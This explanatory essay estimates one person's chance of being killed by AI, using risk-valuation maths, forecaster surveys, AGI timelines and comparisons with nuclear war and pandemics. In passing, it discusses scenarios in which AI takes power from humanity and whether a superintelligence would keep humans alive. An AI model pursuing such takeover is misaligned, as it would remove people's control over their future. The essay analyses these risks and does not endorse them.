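# Selfish reasons to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe

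## What counts as a selfish reason, and the sum that tests it

An AI catastrophe is a disaster in which advanced artificial intelligence kills a large part of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Most of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who want to prevent such a disaster usually appeal to the good of others, including those not yet born. A selfish reason is one that would motivate someone with only narrow self-interest, which is concern for one's own survival, length of life and quality of life.

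The question owes much of its present form to a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022) objected to calling AI safety a longtermist cause. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. The post argued that AGI would probably arrive within the author's lifetime, so the danger falls on people now alive. It said the longtermist label made that danger sound remote and drew newcomers into arguments about whether future people matter before they had heard anything about AI.

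The author compared their own chance of dying young from AI with their chance of dying young from anything else. In a list of caveats, the author wrote that this probably did not justify working on the problem for purely selfish reasons, because one person's effect on the problem is tiny even when the danger to that person is fairly high. The author saw working on AI safety as no more selfish than working on climate change.

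### Four kinds of concern

Concern about a risk that could kill people alive today can be altruistic, though it is easily mistaken for a selfish concern. *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, another online post, contrasted the risks that selfish and altruistic people might accept, and a commenter replied that the real divide lay between longtermists and non-longtermists. But two groups are too few, because someone who rejects longtermism may still care about all eight billion other people, or only a few of them.

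A thought experiment in Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) helps to separate the positions. Scheffler asked his audience to imagine that they would live a normal life span, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after their death. He expected that few people would be indifferent to this, and concluded that things other than our own experiences matter to us. Someone might object that thinking about the asteroid is itself unpleasant, so even here people care only about themselves. Scheffler answered that there would be nothing to be distressed about unless the event already mattered.

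Scheffler did not use the case to compare moral views, but it does this well with a few additions. Suppose the person hears about the asteroid decades ahead and can afford one of three things:

- a shelter that will certainly keep their own children alive and well for the rest of their natural lives
- a rocket with a nine in ten chance of delaying the collision by 150 years, after which nothing can stop it
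- a rocket with a one in ten chance of knocking the asteroid away for good.

If this person is narrowly self-interested, they keep the money, since the asteroid cannot shorten their life. If they also care about their family, they buy the shelter. On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, here those alive now. Someone who holds this view chooses the delay, because a nine in ten chance for everyone alive outweighs certainty for a few. A longtermist who expects humanity to have a long and good future takes the last option, because only that one could save the generations who would otherwise never exist.

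An AI catastrophe in the next few decades would threaten all of these concerns at once, which is probably why people conflate them. But the person-affecting view is not selfish, because it counts a stranger's life as much as one's own. It also has more than one version. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that it is unclear what a person-affecting approach implies about how bad extinction would be.

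Quality of life slightly blurs the boundary of narrow self-interest. Scheffler argued that many projects would lose their point in the doomsday case. His example was cancer research, since a cure may be a long way off and is worth having mainly because it would help many people for a long time. A researcher who lives for that work would have a worse life if she knew about the asteroid. But that loss depends on caring about something beyond oneself, so a perfectly selfish person would not suffer it.

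### Catastrophe, extinction and one's own death

Forecasts about AI often give the chance of an existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it to include both the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and a permanent, drastic cut in what that life could achieve. Human extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe.

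People can survive the other kinds of existential catastrophe. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population survives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to take permanent control of the world. An AI that took power from humans and left them alive would be a similar case. A selfish person has good reason to fear living under such a regime, but a probability of death does not measure how well they would live.

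A catastrophe can also threaten a person's life without being existential. A pandemic that killed a third of humanity could easily kill the person doing the sum, but it would not be existential if the rest recovered. Greaves allows for a case in which AI replaces humanity and then creates large numbers of beings with very good lives. That need not count as an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view, but for anyone who cares only about staying alive, it would be as bad as any other extinction.

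To estimate their own chance of dying in an existential catastrophe, a person needs more than the probability that one will happen. They also need to know whether it would happen in their lifetime and how likely it would be to kill them.

### The test

Self-interest alone justifies an act if the act lowers one's own probability of death by enough to repay its cost. In symbols:

Δp × V > c

Here Δp is how much the act lowers the person's probability of death, V is the value to them of their remaining life, and c is what they give up in money, time or comfort, minus any pay or enjoyment they get from the act. If someone would happily do a job anyway, c is zero or less and any fall in risk passes the test, though safety is then hardly their reason for taking the job.

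Everybody dies eventually, so a probability of death is only informative for a stated period. The usual measure is the mortality hazard, the chance that someone alive at the start of a given year will die during it. An act might lower this hazard in one year or in many.

The changes involved are often very small, so a useful unit is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death (Howard, 2009, *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*). Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, coined the term in 1980. Running a marathon carries about seven micromorts and a general anaesthetic about ten, according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*. Getting out of bed at the age of 45 carries six, which adds up to a roughly 0.2% chance of dying over a year of mornings.

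The micromort works best for single events. A cigarette carries only 0.21 micromorts, which makes smoking look harmless because the count leaves out the slow damage. The statistician David Spiegelhalter introduced the microlife, equal to half an hour of life expectancy, to measure habits like smoking.

Writers on AI have added a similar unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. For any one person, it equals a micromort only if the catastrophe would kill them. If they would have an even chance of surviving, removing one microdoom saves them half a micromort.

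If V is $10 million, avoiding a micromort is worth $10. A drive of about 370 miles in Britain carries roughly one micromort from collisions. If someone could make the same trip by train at almost no risk, safety alone would justify paying up to about $10 extra for the ticket. If the train costs $40 more, they need another reason to take it, such as wanting to read on the way.

The sum can also be done in time. For a person with fifty years left to live, avoiding one micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, saves about 26 minutes of expected life. Giving up an hour to avoid it is therefore a bad trade, unless the person enjoys how they spend that hour.

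### Where the $10 million comes from

Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. It is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used it to weigh the benefits of pollution rules, and EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives this example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them.

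The evidence comes partly from surveys and partly from behaviour, such as the extra wages that workers want for dangerous jobs or the price that drivers pay for safety features. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value at $14.2 million for 2025, or about $14 a micromort. The Salata Institute's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* describes the EPA's decision to ignore the health benefits of cleaner air in its rules. That decision doesn't change how much people are willing to pay for their own safety.

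The result depends heavily on income. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a US figure of about $13.4 million, which is 156 times American income per head, and applies the same ratio to other countries. Its world average for 2024 is 3.76 million international dollars (a unit that adjusts for price differences). The figure is lower for poorer people because they have less money to spend on safety, not because their lives matter less. An act with a fixed dollar price will therefore fail the test sooner for them.

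The figure is also an imperfect measure of selfishness. A parent may buy a safer car partly so that their children don't lose a parent, and a purely selfish buyer might pay less. But it is hard to improve on as a rough value for V, because it is based on what people give up to protect themselves.

### Why it works only for small risks

The name "value of a statistical life" misleads people. The figure is meant for changes in risk of about the size that EPA rules typically produce, which the agency says is up to 1 in 1,000 a year. A value of $10 million does not mean that anyone would accept death in exchange for $10 million, or that they would pay that much to escape certain death, which most people could not afford.

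Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, worked out what happens with larger risks. They considered a rational person who has wealth w and a probability p of dying, and who cares only about their own outcomes. The most that this person would pay, m, for a cut of size r in the risk is the amount that leaves them exactly as well off as before:

p·U(dead, w) + (1 − p)·U(alive, w) = (p − r)·U(dead, w − m) + (1 − p + r)·U(alive, w − m)

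U stands for how good each outcome is for the person. Money is normally worth more to them if they are alive than if they are dead, which has two opposing effects.

Pratt and Zeckhauser call one of them the "high-payment" effect. As people spend more on safety, they get poorer, and each further dollar is harder to give up. In their worked example, a person with wealth of 50 faces a 25% chance of death and would pay at most 15.7 to reduce it to 18.75%. Scaling up the price this person puts on a very small reduction would give 20 for the same cut. The gap is much wider for removing the whole 25%, where scaling up gives 80, more than the person owns, and the equation gives about 36.

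Under the "dead-anyway" effect, a person who will probably die has less use for money and should be readier to spend it. Someone playing Russian roulette should therefore pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet, although most people feel the opposite. This is the only way the size of a danger affects the sum, and for most dangers it adds little. Even if money is worth nothing after death, the value of a small cut in risk rises only by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability of dying. A 25% danger makes avoiding a micromort worth at most a third more. A 95% danger could make it worth twenty times as much, or $200 instead of $10, which is still small compared with years of work.

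Simple multiplication is safe for changes in risk of up to about 1 in 1,000, but it needs correcting by about 1 in 100. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, a study of COVID-19 policy, adjusted the value because the risks in its model could change by nearly 1 in 100 in a single year.

### A large danger can fail the test

Under this test, an act counts only for the amount of risk it removes, however large the risk it targets.

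Suppose 20,000 people live below a dam that has a 10% chance of bursting and drowning them all. A repair would cost $20 million, and each dollar towards it lowers the danger by the same amount. If one resident gives $1,000, that pays for 1/20,000 of the repair and lowers the resident's own chance of death by five micromorts. That reduction is worth $50 to the resident, or about $56 with the largest possible dead-anyway effect, so the gift is a clear mistake on selfish grounds.

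The same resident has a 30-micromort risk of dying in a house fire, and a $20 smoke alarm would remove a third of it. Those ten micromorts are worth $100, so the alarm is a good buy. Although the dam is more than 3,000 times as dangerous as the fire, the selfish resident should buy the alarm and give nothing to the dam.

Yet if all 20,000 residents gave $1,000, each would avoid a 10% chance of death, which is a bargain by any reasonable valuation. But a safe dam is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. Each resident therefore does best by free riding, which means enjoying the benefit while letting others pay for it.

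The same reasoning applies to people who add to a danger. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* argues that a person might strongly want humanity to survive and still be better off using a risky AI system, because the extra risk to them is small compared with the benefit. If other people would take the risk anyway, holding back reduces that person's risk even less.

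## One person's chance of being killed by AI

The residents below the dam knew that it had a 10% chance of bursting. Nobody has a figure like that for AI, so anyone who wants to know their own risk has to build it from smaller guesses. The general formula is:

P = Σ S(t) × A(t) × D(t) × K(t)

The Σ means that the four numbers are multiplied together for each future year t, and the results are added up.

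- S(t) is the chance that nothing else has killed the person before year t.
- A(t) is the chance, judged from today, that AGI first arrives in year t.
- D(t) is the chance that AGI arriving in that year leads to a catastrophe.
- K(t) is the share of people the catastrophe kills, which also serves as the chance that it kills this particular person.

Suppose someone has a 98% chance of being alive in 2035 and AGI has a 5% chance of arriving that year. If AGI then has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills half of humanity, 2035 adds 0.245 percentage points to the person's risk, or 2,450 micromorts.

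The formula assumes the person dies in the year AGI arrives, but the death could come years later. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the time until AI reaches a given ability, the time until humans can no longer change the outcome, and the time until everyone is dead. A long gap between AGI and death would lower P a little, since the person might die of something else first. The formula also leaves out deaths from weaker AI. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes one route to catastrophe in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, which might not require AGI.

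### The 2022 calculation

The pseudonymous 2022 post that objected to the longtermist label contains a simple version of this calculation. Its author, a 23-year-old man in the UK, estimated his chance of dying within 30 years. He used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for the arrival of AGI, and his result implies that the forecast gave about a 47% chance of AGI by 2052. He took his figure for the danger, 7.9%, from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and used the same figure for every year. He treated every catastrophe as fatal, so K was 1.

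Multiplying 47% by 7.9% gives a 3.7% chance of being killed by AI. His risk of dying young from everything else was 5.3%, according to British actuarial tables, which list the chance of dying at each age. His total chance of dying young was therefore 9%, and AI accounted for 41% of it.

The tables combine all other causes of death. The author estimated that no single one accounts for more than a quarter of the total, or about 1.3%. On these numbers, AI was nearly three times as likely as any other cause to kill him young.

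A commenter called nostalgebraist found a mistake in the spreadsheet. The column for other causes allowed for the chance that the man was already dead, but the AI column did not, because the author had left out S. The correction is small because few men die between 23 and 53. It takes at most 5.3% off the AI figure, leaving at least 3.5%, and AI's share stays at about 40%.

The author thought the inputs were too low. He guessed there was a 25% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived, and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2040. That makes a 12.5% risk by 2040, more than twice his risk from everything else over the full 30 years. He also suspected that the danger would be higher if AGI came soon, because there would be less time to make it safe, but he kept the danger constant to stay close to the published reports.

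### The 2023 simulation

A year later, another pseudonymous forum user simulated the possible lives of someone born in 2001 and living in the US. In each run, the person faces the ordinary odds of dying every year until AGI arrives. The arrival date, which has a median of 2034, comes from forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. AGI may then kill the person, but the later it arrives, the better the odds of survival. If the person survives, there is an 80% chance that AGI leads to a cure for ageing, after an average of five years, during which the person still faces the ordinary odds of dying.

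These were the results:

| How the life turns out | Chance |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI arrives | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves ageing | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before the cure | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% |

Of every 100 of these simulated people, 90 live to see AGI and 35 die from it. The user was therefore assuming that AGI had about a 39% chance (35/90) of killing everyone, five times the figure in the 2022 calculation.

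The user also ran a milder version, with a median arrival date of 2056. The chance that AGI kills everyone started at 15% if it arrived in 2023 and fell steadily to 1% by 2060. In most age groups, only about 1–4% of people died from AGI. The most common outcomes were dying before AGI arrived and living to see ageing solved.

Someone born in 2001 would be 55 in 2056 and very probably still alive, so AGI's later arrival explains little of that drop in their risk. Their risk falls mainly because the user assumed that AGI becomes much safer with time. On the milder curve, AGI arriving in 2056 has about a 1.3% chance of killing everyone.

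A commenter objected to the five-year wait for a cure because experiments on ageing require people to age. This is a good reason to doubt the 43%, but it doesn't affect the 35%, since those deaths happen before any cure.

### A large share of a small risk

The 41% in the 2022 post is a share of early deaths, which are themselves unlikely. Nostalgebraist thought the figure therefore shouldn't motivate anyone. Someone who dies young is more likely to have been killed by a bus than by Alzheimer's disease, because buses kill people of all ages and Alzheimer's mostly kills the old, but nobody concludes from this that they should worry more about buses. According to nostalgebraist, the 41% would be the right number only for someone who placed no value on their life after 2052.

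The comparison depends heavily on the choice of 30 years. The author admitted that over a long enough period his chance of dying from other causes would approach 100%, while his chance of dying from AI could not exceed 7.9%. But he argued that dying young is worse than dying old, because a young man who avoids being hit by a bus probably has 60 years left, whereas a man who avoids Alzheimer's will soon die of something else.

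The amount of life a person can expect to lose takes both points into account. Suppose that if AI killed the 23-year-old, he would be about 40 and would otherwise have lived to 80. A 3.7% chance of losing 40 years reduces his expected lifespan by about a year and a half. This is a serious loss, though much less startling than 41%, and the figure doesn't depend on supposing that he dies young.

### Catastrophes that people survive

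Carlsmith's 7.9% estimate was for existential catastrophe, and he worried mainly about humanity losing power, which need not kill anyone. The 2022 calculation counted every such catastrophe as fatal. If half of them killed the man who did the calculation, his risk of dying from AI would fall to about 1.9%, and AI's share of his risk of early death would fall to 26%.

Recent warnings have the same ambiguity. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on the "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quotation doesn't mention extinction, although the headline does. Some other harms that forecasters worry about are even less closely tied to death. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example,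 experts estimate a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the eight largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040.

How many people would die if AI took over depends on what the AI wanted to do with them. One view is that a superintelligence bent on expansion would have no reason to keep humans alive, because it could make anything they had to trade and learn about them from records or simulations. The opposing view is that keeping humans alive would take almost none of such a system's resources, so it might do so if it cared about them even slightly, or if it thought it might one day meet aliens who cared about them.

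People who hold the second view can give very different figures for doom and for extinction. One experienced forecaster put doom at 20–30% and literal extinction below 5%. The gap is only partly reassuring to a selfish person, because an AI that spared a million people would not cause extinction but would still kill 7,999 out of every 8,000. K therefore has to include deaths in catastrophes that leave survivors.

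### Who makes the estimates

The 2022 calculation came with a warning that its figures were probably biased upwards, because the only people who had analysed the question in depth were already inclined to take it seriously. There is now some evidence on how large this bias can be.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members polled before a Harvard event gave a median estimate of about 50% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. The organisers had adapted the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The paper lists the self-selected audience first among the likely reasons for the gap, and also mentions a change in the wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

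The same thing happens in groups that know the subject well. In February 2026, 59 people at an event reported on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a median probability of 25% to extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. Despite this worry, their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, though what AI will be able to do within a year is much easier to predict than whether humanity will end.

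Selection can also lower the estimates. People who doubt the danger often cite a 2023 study in which skilled forecasters gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, even after long discussions with people who were worried. The organisers had picked these forecasters because they were sceptical, so the figure is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe.

In an essay from June 2025, the writer worked through a chain of claims about AI and estimated a 31% chance of doom by 2040. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed fairly calm, and by 0.2 because of the sceptical forecasters, which left 2.8%. Without the last adjustment, which relied on a group chosen for its scepticism, his estimate would have been about 14%, five times as high.

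### A guess next to a life table

Some readers of the 2022 post objected to comparing the two risks at all. One commenter thought it misleading to put the figures side by side as if they were the same kind of number, since actuarial tables come from counting people who have died and the AI figure is a prediction about something that has never happened.

The author answered that the tables were less reliable than they looked. To use them for the next 30 years, he had to assume that medicine would not improve and that there would be no terrible pandemic or major war. He agreed that the AI figure was even less reliable, but he saw this as a difference of degree. He said that a government has to weigh the risk of nuclear war against more ordinary dangers, even though its estimates for nuclear war are necessarily speculative.

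Another commenter asked for error bars. If the AI figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, it could be anything from 0.37% to 37%, and AI's share of early deaths would be between about 6% and 87%. The commenter argued that with a range that wide, nobody could say that AI was the author's most likely reason to die young.

The author wasn't sure what a range around his estimate would mean, since a probability already expresses uncertainty. The range might describe what he would believe if he thought about the question for much longer. Someone else added that error bars on guesses can make them look more scientific than they are.

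A person deciding whether to buy a smoke alarm or change jobs needs a single probability, even when the range of estimates is wide. A wide range doesn't justify rounding the risk down to zero either. If 0.37%, 3.7% and 37% seem equally likely to be correct, the number to act on is their average, 13.7%. This kind of uncertainty therefore makes the risk larger than the middle estimate, although nearly all of the increase comes from the highest estimate.

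But the claim that AI is the most likely cause of an early death is fragile. AI came first because 3.7% is more than 1.3%, so an error by a factor of three would have been enough to change the order, and errors of that size are easy to make here. The wording of a question can change estimates by far more. In one 2023 survey, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the answer had to be given as odds of one in some number, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

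Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, recently estimated the danger at 10–20%. Scribner quotes him as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

### When AGI might arrive

Forecasters expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2022. Of the 59 people in the February 2026 survey, 73% gave at least even odds that AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy by 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts for a narrower milestone, AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. In spring 2026, the median expert gave even odds of reaching it by 2030. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, said 2028, and the public said 2037.

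In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. They all thought that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development a lot. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher bar than AGI.

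Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They then extended several recent trends, most of which pointed to the AI researcher arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

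These methods share much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, thought the group had gone a little too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and considered it realistic but unlikely that humanity would lose control of its future that year.

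### How dangerous AGI might be

Estimates of the danger have not converged. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 14.4% as AI researchers' mean estimate of extinction risk within 100 years, from a 2023 survey, and lists individual estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Some people are estimating the chance of extinction and others the chance of a permanent loss of control, so the numbers are not all directly comparable.

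The survey is also getting old. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked other forum users for a more recent one with a similar result (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*). The two AlexChalk already knew of were even older.

Some newer estimates are explicitly about death, but they come from individuals. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance of extinction and called that "ridiculously high". Both work on AI safety, so the point about self-selection applies to them too, but they also know the technology far better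 than most survey respondents.

### The sum with newer numbers

The table below repeats the 2022 calculation for a man who is 23 now, over the next 30 years. It keeps the old figure of 5.3% for all other causes of death. His chance of being alive when AGI arrives is so close to 100% that it doesn't visibly affect the results.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives within 30 years | 60% | 90% | 98% |
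| AGI leads to a catastrophe | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| The catastrophe kills him | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| **His chance of being killed by AI** | **0.3%** | **4.5%** | **35%** |
| AI's share of his chance of dying before 53 | 5% | 46% | 87% |

The middle case uses a danger between the researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16%. The high case is close to what the 2023 simulation assumed, though people such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts the danger above 95%, would find it optimistic. The low case suits someone who expects AGI to be fairly safe, though a committed sceptic would go lower. The 50% chance that a catastrophe would kill him, used in the first two columns, is the least well-supported number in the table, because hardly anyone has tried to estimate it. If it were 20%, the middle result would drop from 4.5% to 1.8%.

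The middle case is close to the original 3.7%, although its inputs are different. AGI now looks almost twice as likely to arrive within 30 years, and the danger is slightly higher, but the table no longer counts every catastrophe as fatal. The low and high cases give nearly the same range, 5% to 87%, that the commenter got in 2022 by assuming a tenfold error, so four more years of evidence about AI have done little to narrow it.

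Most of that range comes from one input, the chance that AGI leads to a catastrophe. It is 40 times as high in the high case as in the low case, while neither of the other two inputs doubles. Timing can make little difference because the chance that AGI arrives by a given date can't exceed 100%. If AGI were certain to arrive by 2052 and nothing else changed, the 2022 post's estimate would rise only from 3.7% to 7.9%.

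### Why the date still matters

Over a shorter period, the risk depends heavily on when AI that beats top experts arrives. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range is an even chance that it arrives before 2028. Combined with the middle case's other figures, that would give the 23-year-old a 2.5% chance, or 25,000 micromorts, of being killed by AI that arrives by then, even if the death came later. His risk of death from everything else averages less than 0.2% a year. If the chance of such AI before 2028 were only one in ten, his risk from it would be 0.5%, still more than double his ordinary risk for a year.

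Two people who compared their forecasts online in 2026 disagreed about how soon the danger would come. One put his chance of dying in a global catastrophe, mostly because of AI, at 10% by mid-2028, 20% by 2030 and about 25% by 2040. That would make AI roughly 95% of his risk of death over the first two years. The other thought only about 1% of the total danger would fall before mid-2028, and more than half of it after 2032.

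The date also matters more to older people. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of killing everyone whenever it arrives. Someone in their late eighties might have a 90% chance of being alive next year and a 10% chance of being alive in a decade. Their risk is 4.5% if AGI arrives next year and 0.5% if it takes ten years. For a 23-year-old, it is about 5% in both cases, unless the extra time makes AGI safer. The 2022 post and the 2023 simulation both treat later AGI as safer.

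## How that chance compares with climate change and other threats

The 2022 post compared AI with the ordinary causes of death in an actuarial table and concluded that AI was its author's most likely reason to die young. It left out every other large disaster, so a commenter added nuclear war to the spreadsheet, assuming a 0.39% chance each year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia and a 50% chance that any given Briton would die in it.

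Together these give a 0.195% chance of death from nuclear war each year, or 5.7% over 30 years. That is slightly more than the author's 5.3% for all ordinary causes, and well above his 3.7% for AI. He was surprised that the risk from nuclear war was close to the risk from ordinary causes, and he added a correction to the post. He still thought AI was the largest existential risk, but he no longer thought it was clearly the largest risk to his own life. He asked readers not to treat the post as an argument for putting AI ahead of other global catastrophes.

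### Extinction risk and personal risk

The author blamed his mistake on thinking of estimates of existential risk. Threats rank differently by personal risk, because a person's risk of dying in a disaster is roughly the chance that it happens multiplied by the share of people it kills.

Suppose that over the next 30 years there is a 1% chance of a disaster that kills everyone, and a 20% chance of a plague that kills a tenth of humanity, after which the survivors rebuild. Each person is then twice as likely to die from the plague (2%) as from the disaster (1%), though someone who cares only about extinction can ignore the plague.

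In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite a Metaculus forecast that gives a 33% chance that the world's population will fall by at least a tenth within five years at some point before 2100. If that danger is the same every year, the chance over the next 30 years is about 15%. Each person's risk of dying in such a disaster over those 30 years is then at least 1.5%, even if none comes close to ending humanity.

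The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates show how much the gap between threats can change when we compare a person's own risk of death instead of existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the existential risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. On those figures, the existential risk from AI is a hundred times that from nuclear war. But Ord also thought there was about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war in that time. The existential risk was much lower because he thought humanity could recover from nearly all such wars. If such a war killed five billion people out of nine billion, someone who would otherwise live through the whole century would have a 2.8% chance of dying in one. If half of AI catastrophes would kill that person, as in the middle case of the earlier table, their risk from AI would be 5%, which is still higher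 than their risk from nuclear war but less than twice as high.

### Nuclear war

The commenter's 0.39% a year is close to the 0.38% that the researcher Luisa Rodriguez got for a war between the US and Russia by combining estimates from experts and superforecasters. Most other estimates are lower. When Shulman and Thornley were writing, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of thermonuclear war before 2070 at 11%, which is about 0.26% a year. Martin Hellman, an engineer, estimated a 0.02–0.5% chance per year of a war that starts with something like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Ord's estimate of 5% a century is about 0.05% a year, and Shulman and Thornley lean towards 3% a century.

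Using Ord's figure instead of the commenter's cuts the Briton's 30-year risk from nuclear war to 0.8%, down from 5.7%. That would put it well below the risks from both AI and ordinary causes. The author was right to withdraw his claim, because he had not checked it against other catastrophes. But the reply doesn't establish that nuclear war is the greater danger.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of nuclear war. The Metaculus question includes any war in which two countries each set off at least 50 sizeable weapons outside their own territory, and India and Pakistan could fight such a war without a bomb falling on Britain. If a quarter of Britons would die in the average qualifying war, the Metaculus forecast implies that a Briton has about a 2% risk of dying in one over 30 years.

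Researchers also disagree about what share of people would die. Much of the expected death toll comes from famine, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and kill most crops. Rodriguez estimated that a war between the US and Russia would starve 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman expects fewer warheads, a milder nuclear winter and more successful emergency measures, but still puts the deaths in the billions. Some scientists doubt that the effect on the climate would be so severe.

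### Engineered pandemics

In the 2022 author's correction, he found it much more plausible that a future pandemic would kill 10–50% of the world's population than that it would kill everyone. A threat like this ranks low among extinction risks but much higher among risks to any one person's life.

Metaculus forecasters gave a 23% chance that, if the population fell by a tenth, an engineered pathogen would be the cause. Multiplied by the 33% chance of such a fall, this gives a 7.6% chance of a pandemic this deadly by 2100, or about 3% over the next 30 years. That 3% chance would add 0.3 percentage points to each person's risk of death if the pandemic killed exactly a tenth of humanity, and about 1.6 points if it killed half.

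A 2008 survey gives a similar answer. People at a conference on global catastrophes gave median estimates of 10% for an engineered pandemic that killed at least a billion people before 2100, and 2% for one that caused extinction. Spread evenly over time, these are 3.4% and 0.7% over 30 years. A billion people was about 15% of the world's population at the time, so a person's risk of dying in such a pandemic would be about 1%, most of it from extinction. Like the respondents to the surveys on AI, people who attend such conferences are probably more worried than most. But Shulman and Thornley point out that the number of people able to cause a biological catastrophe has grown and will probably keep growing.

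### About 1% per decade

Shulman and Thornley combined the risks from the three threats into a single estimate for Americans. Their chapter is mainly about what governments should spend on prevention, but this estimate can be checked separately. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war.

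1. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe.
2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade.
3. The world's population will stay below nine billion until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. Multiplying 1.85% by 5/9 gives 1.03%.
4. About 6% of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which brings the average risk down to roughly 1%.

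By one estimate, the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident. That is around 10,000 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) per decade, compared with 1,000 for cars.

AI accounts for 0.58 percentage points of the total, nuclear war for 0.28 and pandemics for 0.17. Even if AI posed no danger, nuclear war and pandemics would together pose a 0.45% risk, more than four times the risk from cars.

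The AI part is the weakest because Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophe, which might not kill five billion people, or even anyone. If only half of AI catastrophes were that deadly, the total would fall to about 0.75%. The pandemic part is probably too low, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge, because Ord's 3% covers only existential catastrophes. It leaves out a plague that killed six billion people but from which civilisation recovered.

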